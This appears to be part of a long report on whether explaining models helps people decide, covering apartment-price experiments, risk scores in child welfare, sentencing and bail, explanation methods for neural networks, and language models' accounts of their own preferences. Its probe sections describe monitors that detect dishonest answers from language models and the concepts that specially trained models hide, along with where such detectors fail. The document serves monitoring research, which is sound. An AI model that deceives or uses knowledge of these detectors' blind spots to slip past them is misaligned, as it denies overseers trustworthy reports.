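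### Four abilities that can come apart

An explanation could improve any of four abilities:

| Ability | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Simulating the model | Gap between the person's guess at the model's output and the real output |
| Following it when it is right | Gap between the person's final estimate and the model's output, in cases where the model does well |
| Catching its mistakes | The same gap in cases where the model is badly wrong, where a wider gap is better |
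| Deciding well overall | Gap between the person's final estimate and what actually happened |

A loan officer who copies every score catches none of the model's mistakes. One who overrides half the scores at random catches some mistakes but throws away many good predictions. Even an officer who can predict the model's output exactly can miss an error, because the officer may know that a missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds without knowing that the bank recorded this applicant's missed payment by mistake.

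### Apartment prices with visible or hidden weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all four abilities in a series of experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

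Some participants saw this two-feature model. Others saw a model with the same weights plus six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw only the prediction. Both models explained 82% of the variance in prices, and their predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, matched on all but one of the test apartments. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

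For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each a flat $2.50. Participants first practised on ten apartments with known sale prices. For each of twelve new apartments, four groups then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

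The last two apartments were unusual. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment at about $1.5 million. Most real apartments with three bathrooms are large, so this weight had probably worked well enough on ordinary cases.

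People who saw two features with their weights were clearly the best at simulating the model. But they followed its predictions for the ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights. Following the model more closely would have helped, because participants with a model did better than those without one but worse than the model alone. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

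On the invented apartment, participants who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who did not. On the real but unusual apartment, participants who saw the weights made larger errors but were not measurably closer to the model's prediction. This is strange, because an estimate between the sale price and the prediction must move towards one as it moves away from the other. Participants without any model did best on this apartment.

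In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worst on the ordinary apartments. They were worst at simulating the model, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the largest errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had registered in advance. One possible cause is that the model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which corrected for bedrooms and bathrooms but may have looked like a mistake.

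### Were people overloaded?

The other three experiments tested possible reasons for these results:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Simulating | Following on ordinary apartments | Correcting the odd apartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Best with two visible weights | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Best with two visible weights | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
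| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated prices before meeting the model | Not measured | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about odd apartments | Not measured | Not tested | Worse with visible weights, unless there was a warning |

(For following, the table compares two visible weights with eight features and hidden weights. The results for correction in the first two experiments refer to the invented apartment.)

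The second experiment ruled out the explanation that people elsewhere in the United States were simply confused by New York prices. The third asked for a price for all twelve apartments before it introduced the model, which allowed Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues to calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who moved towards the model's prediction from people who already agreed with it. It did not differ clearly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden weights. It also did not differ clearly between predictions that the researchers attributed to a model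 and those they attributed to a "human expert".

This time, showing the weights did not worsen people's price estimates for the odd apartments. The researchers suggested two possible reasons. People who had already priced an apartment themselves may have noticed its strange layout before the weights could distract them. Or the worse estimates in the earlier experiments may have come from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In those experiments, people could see their own guess at the model's output while they estimated the price. Those who knew the weights had guessed the output accurately, so their guesses were too high because the model overpriced these apartments.

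The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and visible weights still made people worse at correcting the model, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into account. The message improved estimates, and among those who saw it, estimates no longer differed significantly between visible and hidden weights.

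This is consistent with the idea that the weights draw attention away from the case, but doesn't prove it. A message that points out the problem should help people no matter why they missed it, including those who put too much faith in a formula that looked sensible. The researchers tested the effect of visible weights separately with and without the message, but did not report whether the message helped people who saw the weights significantly more than those who didn't.

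The practical suggestions are easy to adopt, though: asking for the user's own estimate first, warning about unusual cases, and keeping the weights hidden until someone asks for them. The experiments also aren't evidence against readable models in general, since the researchers had found the odd apartments by looking at the weight on bathrooms and thinking about where it would fail. An analyst with a free afternoon can study the weights this way, but participants had only a minute per apartment.

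### How much an explanation could help at most

When an explanation has no effect, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been nothing left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome and always picks the action with the best average result. Three differences matter:

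1. Value of the information = ideal result using the features − ideal result ignoring them
2. Room for an explanation = ideal result using the features − ideal result using only the staff's unaided decisions
3. Actual effect = staff's result with the explanation − staff's result without it

The invented lender can serve as an example. It earns €300 on a repaid loan and loses €700 on a default. Suppose its applicants fall into four equally large groups, and that its officers see the score but no explanation:

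| Probability of default | Average profit if granted | Ideal decision | Officers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | €220 | Grant | Grant |
| 0.23 | €70 | Grant | Grant |
| 0.40 | −€100 | Refuse | Grant half |
| 0.60 | −€300 | Refuse | Refuse |

Without looking at individual applicants, the lender does best by refusing everyone and earning nothing, since granting every loan would lose €27.50 per applicant. The ideal decisions earn €72.50 per applicant, so this is the value of the information. The officers already earn €60, and no rule based only on their decisions would earn more. An explanation can therefore add at most €12.50 per applicant. If a trial finds that it adds €5, that is 40% of the possible gain.

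The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because a program calculates it from the features and the prediction, which the decision-maker already has. An explanation can therefore only help people who don't make full use of that information. The limit is higher if the officers have relevant information that the model lacks, such as which missed payments were the bank's errors. In that case, Guo and colleagues add the officers' decisions to the information the ideal decision-maker can use.

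They applied the method to two earlier studies in which people classified texts with help from AI. In the first, people had little success at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may have been unrelated to the information the explanation gave about the model. In the second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

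Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI help. About half of the studies provided explanations, which on average did not significantly improve the quality of decisions. Explanations did help with the hotel reviews, though, so an average across studies can hide tasks where they help.

A lack of room for improvement can't explain the results of the apartment experiments, because participants would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

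Experiments on criminal justice have mostly tested whether a score helps at all, and less often whether a readable model helps more than an opaque one. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research. In one experiment, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw an algorithm's prediction, and changed their own in only 7% of cases. In another, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but still did much worse than the algorithm alone, as with the apartments. The advice's effect on high-risk defendants also differed by race.

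### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong scores

Unlike the participants in these experiments, staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are responsible for real people. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20. Two models estimate how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call without investigating.

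Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had put wrong values into the models, often zeros for families with a recorded history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff had seen and what staff had done. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out those that the law required staff to investigate.

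The score clearly influenced which calls the staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, probably because the county lacked the resources for more. But among the calls whose correct score would have required a supervisor's approval to close, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Yet they did not blindly follow wrong scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those where the score understated the risk, and around 30% of the rest. They investigated 57% of calls wrongly labelled as needing approval to close, compared with 66% of all calls with this label. They were worse at spotting overstated risks below the top of the scale.

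The investigators' findings support these choices. Among the families they investigated in the 11-to-15 band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the score had understated and for 15% of the rest. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the launch to 21% after it.

Among the calls with the highest *correct* scores, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they had seen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the displayed score hardly mattered for these calls, although the share investigated had jumped when the tool arrived. The tool may have made staff look more closely at the records, which would explain both findings, but the study can't show this because it compares past decisions, and the correct score is itself only an estimate of risk.

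De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had the call itself and the county's records, which still showed the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, which won't be true of people hired later.

The score came without an explanation, and it is unclear whether one would have helped. A list of factors like Sibyl's might have shown "no earlier referrals" for a family with many on file, and someone would have noticed the fault within days. But staff might instead have relied on the list and stopped opening the file.

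### Risk scores for judges in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended against prison or jail for people convicted of nonviolent felonies who had low scores, and allowed longer sentences for sex offenders who had high scores. Judges did not have to follow the guidelines in either case.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared offenders whose risk scores were just above or just below the cut-off for a recommendation to avoid incarceration. The two groups are much alike, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off is probably an effect of the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the offenders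 who received the recommendation avoided incarceration.

Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after judges began receiving the scores. Judges gave more prison time to people with high scores and less to people with low scores, while total prison time for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges find the most dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen. They found no robust evidence that it did.

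Part of the reason is that judges had another aim. They have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but young people get high scores because they reoffend more. Relative to older offenders, the scores raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by 12%. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 19-year-old may have understood the risk correctly, so it would be wrong to count every departure from the score as an error.

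Reoffending was also hard to predict. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variance, which reduces the typical error by less than 2% compared with guessing the average. Both models could still sort many offenders into higher and lower risk, but judges may have known much of this already. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

Racial disparities did not change measurably across the state, but they grew in the courts that relied on the scores most. There, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

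The state meant the sex-offender score to allow longer sentences, but on balance it led to shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. If so, judges used the score more for this protection than for the information it gave them.

The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), again reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that if judges had followed the scores strictly, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. Whether that would have been better depends on the purpose of sentencing, which no explanation of the score could settle.

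### A randomised trial in Dane County

The strongest design comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide whether an arrested person can go home on a written promise to return, called a signature bond, or must first deposit cash bail. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor points score for defendants awaiting trial, together with a recommendation the court derives from it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes it as the first field experiment of its kind.

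From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab randomly chose half of the hearings. In those hearings, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides saw the score. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners did not have to follow the score.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases from the trial. Decisions agreed with the score's recommendation 70% of the time when made without the score and about 75% of the time when made with it. When the two differed, the recommendation was usually harsher than the decision.

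To judge whether decisions improved, the researchers had to get around a gap in the data. Nobody can observe what a person on cash bail would have done on a signature bond. But because chance decided which hearings had the score, about the same number of people in each half would have behaved well on a signature bond. That makes it possible to compare the mistakes:

wrongly released = people released who then misbehaved

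wrongly bailed = everyone who would have behaved − people released who behaved

The researchers don't know how many people in each half would behave if released, but that number cancels out when they subtract one half's mistakes from the other's. Suppose each half has 1,000 people and the commissioner releases 750 from each. Without the score, 150 of those released misbehave and 600 behave. With it, 140 misbehave and 610 behave. The score has prevented 10 wrongful releases and 10 unnecessary demands for bail, or 20 mistakes.

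In the real data, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new offence or a new violent offence. For missed court dates and violent offences, following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner, mainly because bail would have been set for more people who would not have missed court or committed a violent offence.

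*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gave the county the final results after two years of follow-up. Commissioners responded to the score. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new offences, 45% got a signature bond when the score was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the first half of the trial and 27% in the second committed a new offence, which is not a significant difference. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

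Danser and colleagues give two likely reasons. First, the score separated high from low risks poorly in Dane County, where people with different scores missed court dates at similar rates. Second, bail itself seemed to change little. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of it, so even a perfect score could have prevented few offences. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, there was little room for any information, including an explanation, to help.

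A third possible reason is that the same commissioners worked both with and without the score. They could have learned which facts improve it and applied them in the hearings without it, which would make the two halves more alike. Something similar happened in a pilot for the third apartment experiment, where people who had seen two weights gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions before seeing them.

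Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that every eligible defendant in custody would have a score from 3 January 2020. The county did not hear until four years later that the scores had made no difference.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

People take some account of a score but still use their own judgement, both in the laboratory and in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies with more favourable results. For example, it found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, which would lower a rate of 40% to 30%. The null result from Dane County deserves more weight, because more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

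The evidence is mixed on whether people should defer to a model. Participants in the apartment experiments lost accuracy by departing from the model, while the commissioners in Dane County did better than their score. Model quality accounts for part of the difference. The apartment model explained 82% of the variance in prices, while the Dane County score barely distinguished higher risks from lower ones.

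It is unclear whether a more complex model would have done better than the simple points score. In a well-known study, following a boosted-tree model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% compared with real judges' bail decisions. But that result was simulated and came from different courts, and in Virginia even the researchers' own model predicted little. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence that complex models predict crime better than simple ones is mixed.

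People in the field also have information that the model lacks, but it helps only those who know which parts of it matter. A study of 62 judges found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release people whose files mentioned aggravating circumstances or violent charges. The judges who did worse also used extra information, but they jailed people for having an address in another state, which hardly predicts misconduct.

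The type of error matters too. Participants had everything they needed on the screen to spot the odd apartment, but they had to realise that the formula didn't suit it. In Allegheny County the formula was fine but its inputs were wrong, and staff could find the correct information by reading the file. A list of the values that went into the score could reveal wrong inputs at once, whereas showing the weights does little to expose them.

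Accountability may also affect how people use a model. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less blindly on automation when they had to answer for the result, and more blindly under time pressure. The apartment participants received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to check more carefully. But accountability can distort decisions too, as with the Virginia judges who may have used low scores to shield themselves from blame.

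None of these field studies tested the same score with and without an explanation. They show whether scores changed decisions and results. Where the scores made no difference to results, an explanation would have had to do more than make the scores clearer to change that.

### A test before introducing a model

A lender, hospital or court could run the following test with its own staff and past cases.

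1. Write down the decision, what each kind of mistake costs, and any aim that the model leaves out, such as leniency towards the young. Decide in advance which result would stop the launch.

2. Calculate the room for improvement. Compare the staff's past decisions with the model's and with the best result that the available information allows. If the gap is worth less than the cost of the explanation, stop here. A lender can do this only for loans it granted.

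3. Choose test cases of three kinds: ordinary ones, unusual ones for which the model is badly wrong, and ones with a deliberate error in an input. Give staff the full file that they would have at work.

4. Ask for a decision on every case before anyone sees the model. Then assign staff at random to get the score alone or the score with the explanation, and ask them to decide again. Assigning people is safer than assigning cases, because someone who has seen the explanation once will remember it.

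5. Include enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80%, each group needs about 290 independent decisions. Decisions by the same person resemble each other. If each person decides 20 cases and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the number roughly doubles to 566, or 29 people per group. A small organisation may have to pool its test with others or accept that it can detect only large effects.

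6. Report the four abilities separately. Ask staff to predict the score for a few new cases, then count how often they follow good scores, how often they correct bad ones, and what their final decisions would have earned or cost.

7. Check what staff think they have learned. Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, propose questions with separate answers for "can't say" and "don't know". If an explanation states only that a loan was refused because of an income of €42,000, the right answer to "Would a higher monthly repayment change the decision?" is "can't say". Someone who confidently answers "no" has read more into the explanation than it contains. Ask how sure they are as well, but don't count confidence as success. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw two weights were more confident in the model and used it no better.

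8. If the results are good, introduce the explanation for a random half of the staff first. Record every override with its reason, and compare real outcomes after six months and again after a year, since the Virginia judges' use of their scores faded. Keep the other half without it until the results are in.

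## Applying the same steps to neural networks

A neural network consists of many small units, and each one starts with a weighted sum, like a regression. The unit then bends the result, most simply by replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes it on. Suppose the invented lender replaces its regression with a very small network that has one such unit between the inputs and the output:

unit = max(0, missed payments + 0.5 × tenths of the credit limit in use − 3)

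log-odds of default = −1.2 + 0.8 × unit

For the refused applicant, with one missed payment and 60% of the limit in use, the unit equals 1. The log-odds are −0.4 and the probability of default is 0.40, as before. But a missed payment no longer has a single weight:

| Credit limit in use | Probability of default, no missed payments | Probability of default, one missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
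| 60% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

A missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds at 60% of the limit but nothing at 20%, because the sum inside the unit stays below zero there. A loan officer could work this out by hand for one unit, but large language models have billions of weights, and nobody assigned a meaning to the units they connect.

Explaining the output is much the same as before. The lender still has to say what counts as default, how often borrowers with a score of 0.40 default, and what the cut-off is. With a language model, the target is further from what people care about, since most of its training rewards predicting the next word, while its users want a true or useful answer. Testing whether an explanation improves decisions also works as before, because the test measures how well the staff decide. The steps in between are harder because reading the weights one by one doesn't show how the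 network reaches its predictions, and each input's contribution to a prediction depends on the other inputs. For photographs and text, there is usually no simple model that predicts nearly as well.

### Questions that are quick for a weighted sum and slow for a network

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classifiers with yes-or-no features by how long a computer needs to answer questions about one decision. In the table, "quick" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Intractable" means no known method is quick for every model of that type, and none exists if standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are true.

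| Question about a decision | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Quick | Intractable |
| Do these particular features settle it, whatever the others are? | Quick | Intractable |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | Quick | Intractable |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Intractable exactly, quick to approximate | Intractable even to approximate |

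Linear classifiers are quick to explain because a program only has to rank the features. Suppose a scorecard gives 4 points for a missed payment, 3 for high credit use, 2 for a new account and 1 for a recent application, and refuses anyone with 6 or more. An applicant with all four has 10 points. Removing the largest item leaves 6, which is still a refusal, but removing the two largest leaves 3, so the applicant needs at least two changes to avoid refusal. Those two items add up to 7, which is enough for a refusal whatever the other answers are.

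Ranking fails for the lender's small network. With no missed payments and 20% of the limit used, the network gives a probability of 0.23. One missed payment doesn't change that, and neither does raising use to 60% of the limit, but both together raise the probability to 0.40. A program that tests one change at a time would miss this, so it may have to try combinations. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and sixty have more than a billion billion.

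These are worst cases. A network with ten yes-or-no features has only 1,024 possible inputs, and a laptop can check them all immediately. The lender can also easily confirm that a *particular* change would reverse a decision by running the network on the altered application. It could therefore give an applicant a correct before-and-after comparison, as the EU's Court of Justice suggested, even if it couldn't prove that no smaller change would reverse the decision.

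The choice of model can make explanations easier to compute. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines several kinds of explanation of what would have changed a result, and proves that most are intractable to find for classifiers in general. It also notes that some questions of this kind can be answered quickly for decision trees and for models in which a feature can push the result in only one direction. A lender could impose this one-direction restriction on a neural network, so that another missed payment never lowers the predicted risk.

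Requiring realistic answers can make a question harder. A lender may want to rule out impossible advice, such as telling a 25-year-old applicant to have 20 years of credit history, and use a second model to recognise realistic cases. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if either model is a network, the question is as hard as it is for a network alone, so even a linear classifier loses its advantage when the second model is a network.

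Barceló and colleagues study what a program can compute about a model, and they don't claim to measure human understanding. People can still misread correctly calculated figures, as the economists and doctors in earlier sections did.

### Fitting a small regression around one case

If nobody can read the whole network, an analyst can try to describe how it behaves near one case. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", is a popular method for this. It builds a surrogate model, as follows:

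1. Divide the case into parts. For a loan these are the features, for a photograph small patches, and for a text the words.
2. Make many altered versions of the case by switching off parts at random. A part that is off takes a *reference value*, such as plain grey for a patch of a photograph.
3. Run the network on every version.
4. Give each version a closeness of exp(−k²/σ²), where k is the number of parts that are off and σ is a width the analyst picks.
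5. Fit a linear regression that predicts the network's outputs from which parts are on.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, write the last step in roughly this form:

choose the weights v that minimise: average of [closeness × (network's output − v · parts that are on)²] + λ × penalty on large weights

The weights v are the explanation. The reference value is hidden in the second step of the list, and it matters as much here as it did for a regression. For the refused applicant and the lender's small network, there are only four versions to run. Counting them equally, adding an intercept and leaving out the penalty gives these weights for three reference cases:

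| Reference case | Missed payment | Credit in use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, 0% of limit in use | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 missed payments, 40% of limit in use | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 missed payments, 50% of limit in use | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

The network gives all three reference cases the same log-odds of −1.2, so the difference to explain is 0.80 in every row. Credit use is three times as important as the missed payment in the second row and about half as important in the third. In the first row, each factor gets 0.40, even though neither has any effect on its own in that comparison. The network's output changes only when both factors change, which a sum of separate contributions can't show.

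The user must also choose the width σ. If versions with one part off count half and the version with both off counts a sixteenth, the second row becomes 0.34 and 0.74. These add up to about 1.1, but the real difference is 0.80. KernelSHAP, a related method, uses a closeness formula that produces Shapley values, so its contributions add up to the real difference. It still needs a reference case.

Local surrogates also give weight to suppressor variables. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain and uses a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise. An ordinary explanation may highlight both regions, and a doctor could wrongly conclude that the unaffected one is involved in the disease.

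Their simplest non-linear example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and unrelated noise, d:

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The class depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so x₃ is pure noise. The best classifier uses x₃ to remove the noise from the other two features, by checking the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Near any case, the slopes of this product for the three features are in the proportion s₂ : s₁ : (s₁ − s₂). If s₁ is 2 and s₂ is −1, the proportion is −1 : 2 : 3, so x₃ has the largest weight even though it carries no information about the class.

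Their remedy, PatternLocal, applies the Pattern method for linear models to the surrogate, using real cases near the one it explains:

pattern of a feature = covariance of the feature with the surrogate's output ÷ variance of the surrogate's output

In the example, the covariance for x₃ is proportional to the first weight minus the second plus the third, which is −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, so the suppressor disappears. But the calculation uses the correlations in the whole data set. In a very narrow neighbourhood, real cases vary about equally in every direction, so the correlations fade and x₃ regains its weight. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to contain the correlation it corrects for, which makes the explanation less local.

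Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images of shapes they had placed against noise, so they knew which pixels mattered, and on brain scans with artificial lesions. On the shapes, it consistently beat the other methods. They tuned each method's settings on images from the same artificial sets, but a hospital could not do this with its own scans because it would not know which pixels mattered. PatternLocal also needs the training data, which the buyer of a commercial model seldom has. An applicant who wants to change their score still needs the surrogate's weights, because the pattern only describes which features vary with the output.

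### Reading a network's internal activity with a probe

A local surrogate treats the network as a sealed box. Anyone who has the network itself can also record what its units do. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, whose features are these recordings. To build one for dishonesty, a researcher runs a language model on texts labelled honest or dishonest, stores the activity of one layer and fits the regression to the labels. A common version, set out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), calculates a weighted sum at every position in the text and averages the results:

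probe score = average over the text of (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

Each a is the activity of one internal component. The formula is as simple as a credit scorecard, but it has thousands of unnamed features.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the lender's network has a second unit that equals 1 if the applicant lives in a city, and the output gives this unit a weight of zero. A probe would identify city-dwellers perfectly, and a regulator might conclude that the lender discriminates by address, but switching the unit off would change no decisions. Units like this are harder to spot in real networks because their outgoing weights are rarely exactly zero, but we can still test for them by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the output changes.

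The weights of a probe can mislead too. Take a signal that is +1 for dishonest texts and −1 for honest ones, and two internal components that share noise:

a₁ = signal + shared noise + own noise

a₂ = shared noise + own noise

If the shared noise has a variance of 4 and each component's own noise a variance of 1, there are two natural ways to find a direction:

| Method | Weight on a₁ | Weight on a₂ | Correct classifications |
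|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| The same, corrected for correlated noise | 1 | −0.8 | 77% |

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives the formulas for both directions. The second multiplies the difference in averages by the inverse of the covariance table, and a well-fitted logistic regression would find the same direction here. This tilted direction is the better detector, so it suits an alarm, but a reader who used its weights to locate the signal would think that a₂ carries almost as much information about dishonesty as a₁, when a₂ carries none. Comparing the averages is a better way to find where the signal appears.

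### How probes compare with other methods

Dishonest answers from a well-trained model may be rare, so Tyagi and Heimersheim asked how few examples a probe needs. They trained several kinds of probe to detect spam emails and, on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, dishonest answers given under pressure. With one to ten positive examples, probes trained on all the available negative examples scored about 0.05 higher in AUC on both tasks than probes trained on equal numbers of each. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain nearly disappeared. Having a language model write one extra example for each real one helped about as much as doubling the real examples, but adding ten or twenty for each real one made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the style of the artificial texts.

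The test sets were half positive and half negative, so the results are a poor guide to how many false alarms a probe would raise in use. If one answer in 1,000 is dishonest and a probe catches half of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, then among 10,000 answers it flags 5 dishonest and about 100 honest ones. About one flag in twenty is right because dishonest answers are so rare, and most sepsis alerts are wrong for the same reason.

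A more ambitious tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to re-express a model's activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that people could read this list. But sparse autoencoders generally failed to beat simpler methods in practical tasks such as lie detection, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods for changing a model's behaviour.

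Another alternative is to use single neurons, the units inside the network, which requires no labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a regression with good labels is still likely to be the better detector.

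Probes can also check newer tools. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to describe another model's activity in words, which can develop blind spots for particular concepts. Linear probes identified with high accuracy which concept each of 20 specially trained models was hiding. So when such a tool misses a concept, the information may still be there. However, there were four models per concept, so the probes may have relied partly on features of the individual models.

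### Checking a language model's account of its own choices

Users can ask a language model for its reasons, which they can't do with any other system in this report. The answer may be plausible without being faithful to how the model produced its output, and regression offers a way to check.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights.

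They then collected 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to them. Its weights are an estimate of what each model really used, and they correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they weighed each attribute:

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
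|---|---|---|
| Original models without the trained preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense can't explain the results, since the original models' answers in the top row hardly matched the weights. The further training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters about whom the models had only their ordinary assumptions, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

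A correlation of 0.54 is less useful for predicting the weight of a single attribute. By the formula for the typical error, predictions made from the reports would still have a typical error equal to 84% of the spread in the weights, or 67% with a correlation of 0.74. But 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and noise in the estimates lowers the correlation, so the reports may have been somewhat more accurate than these correlations imply.

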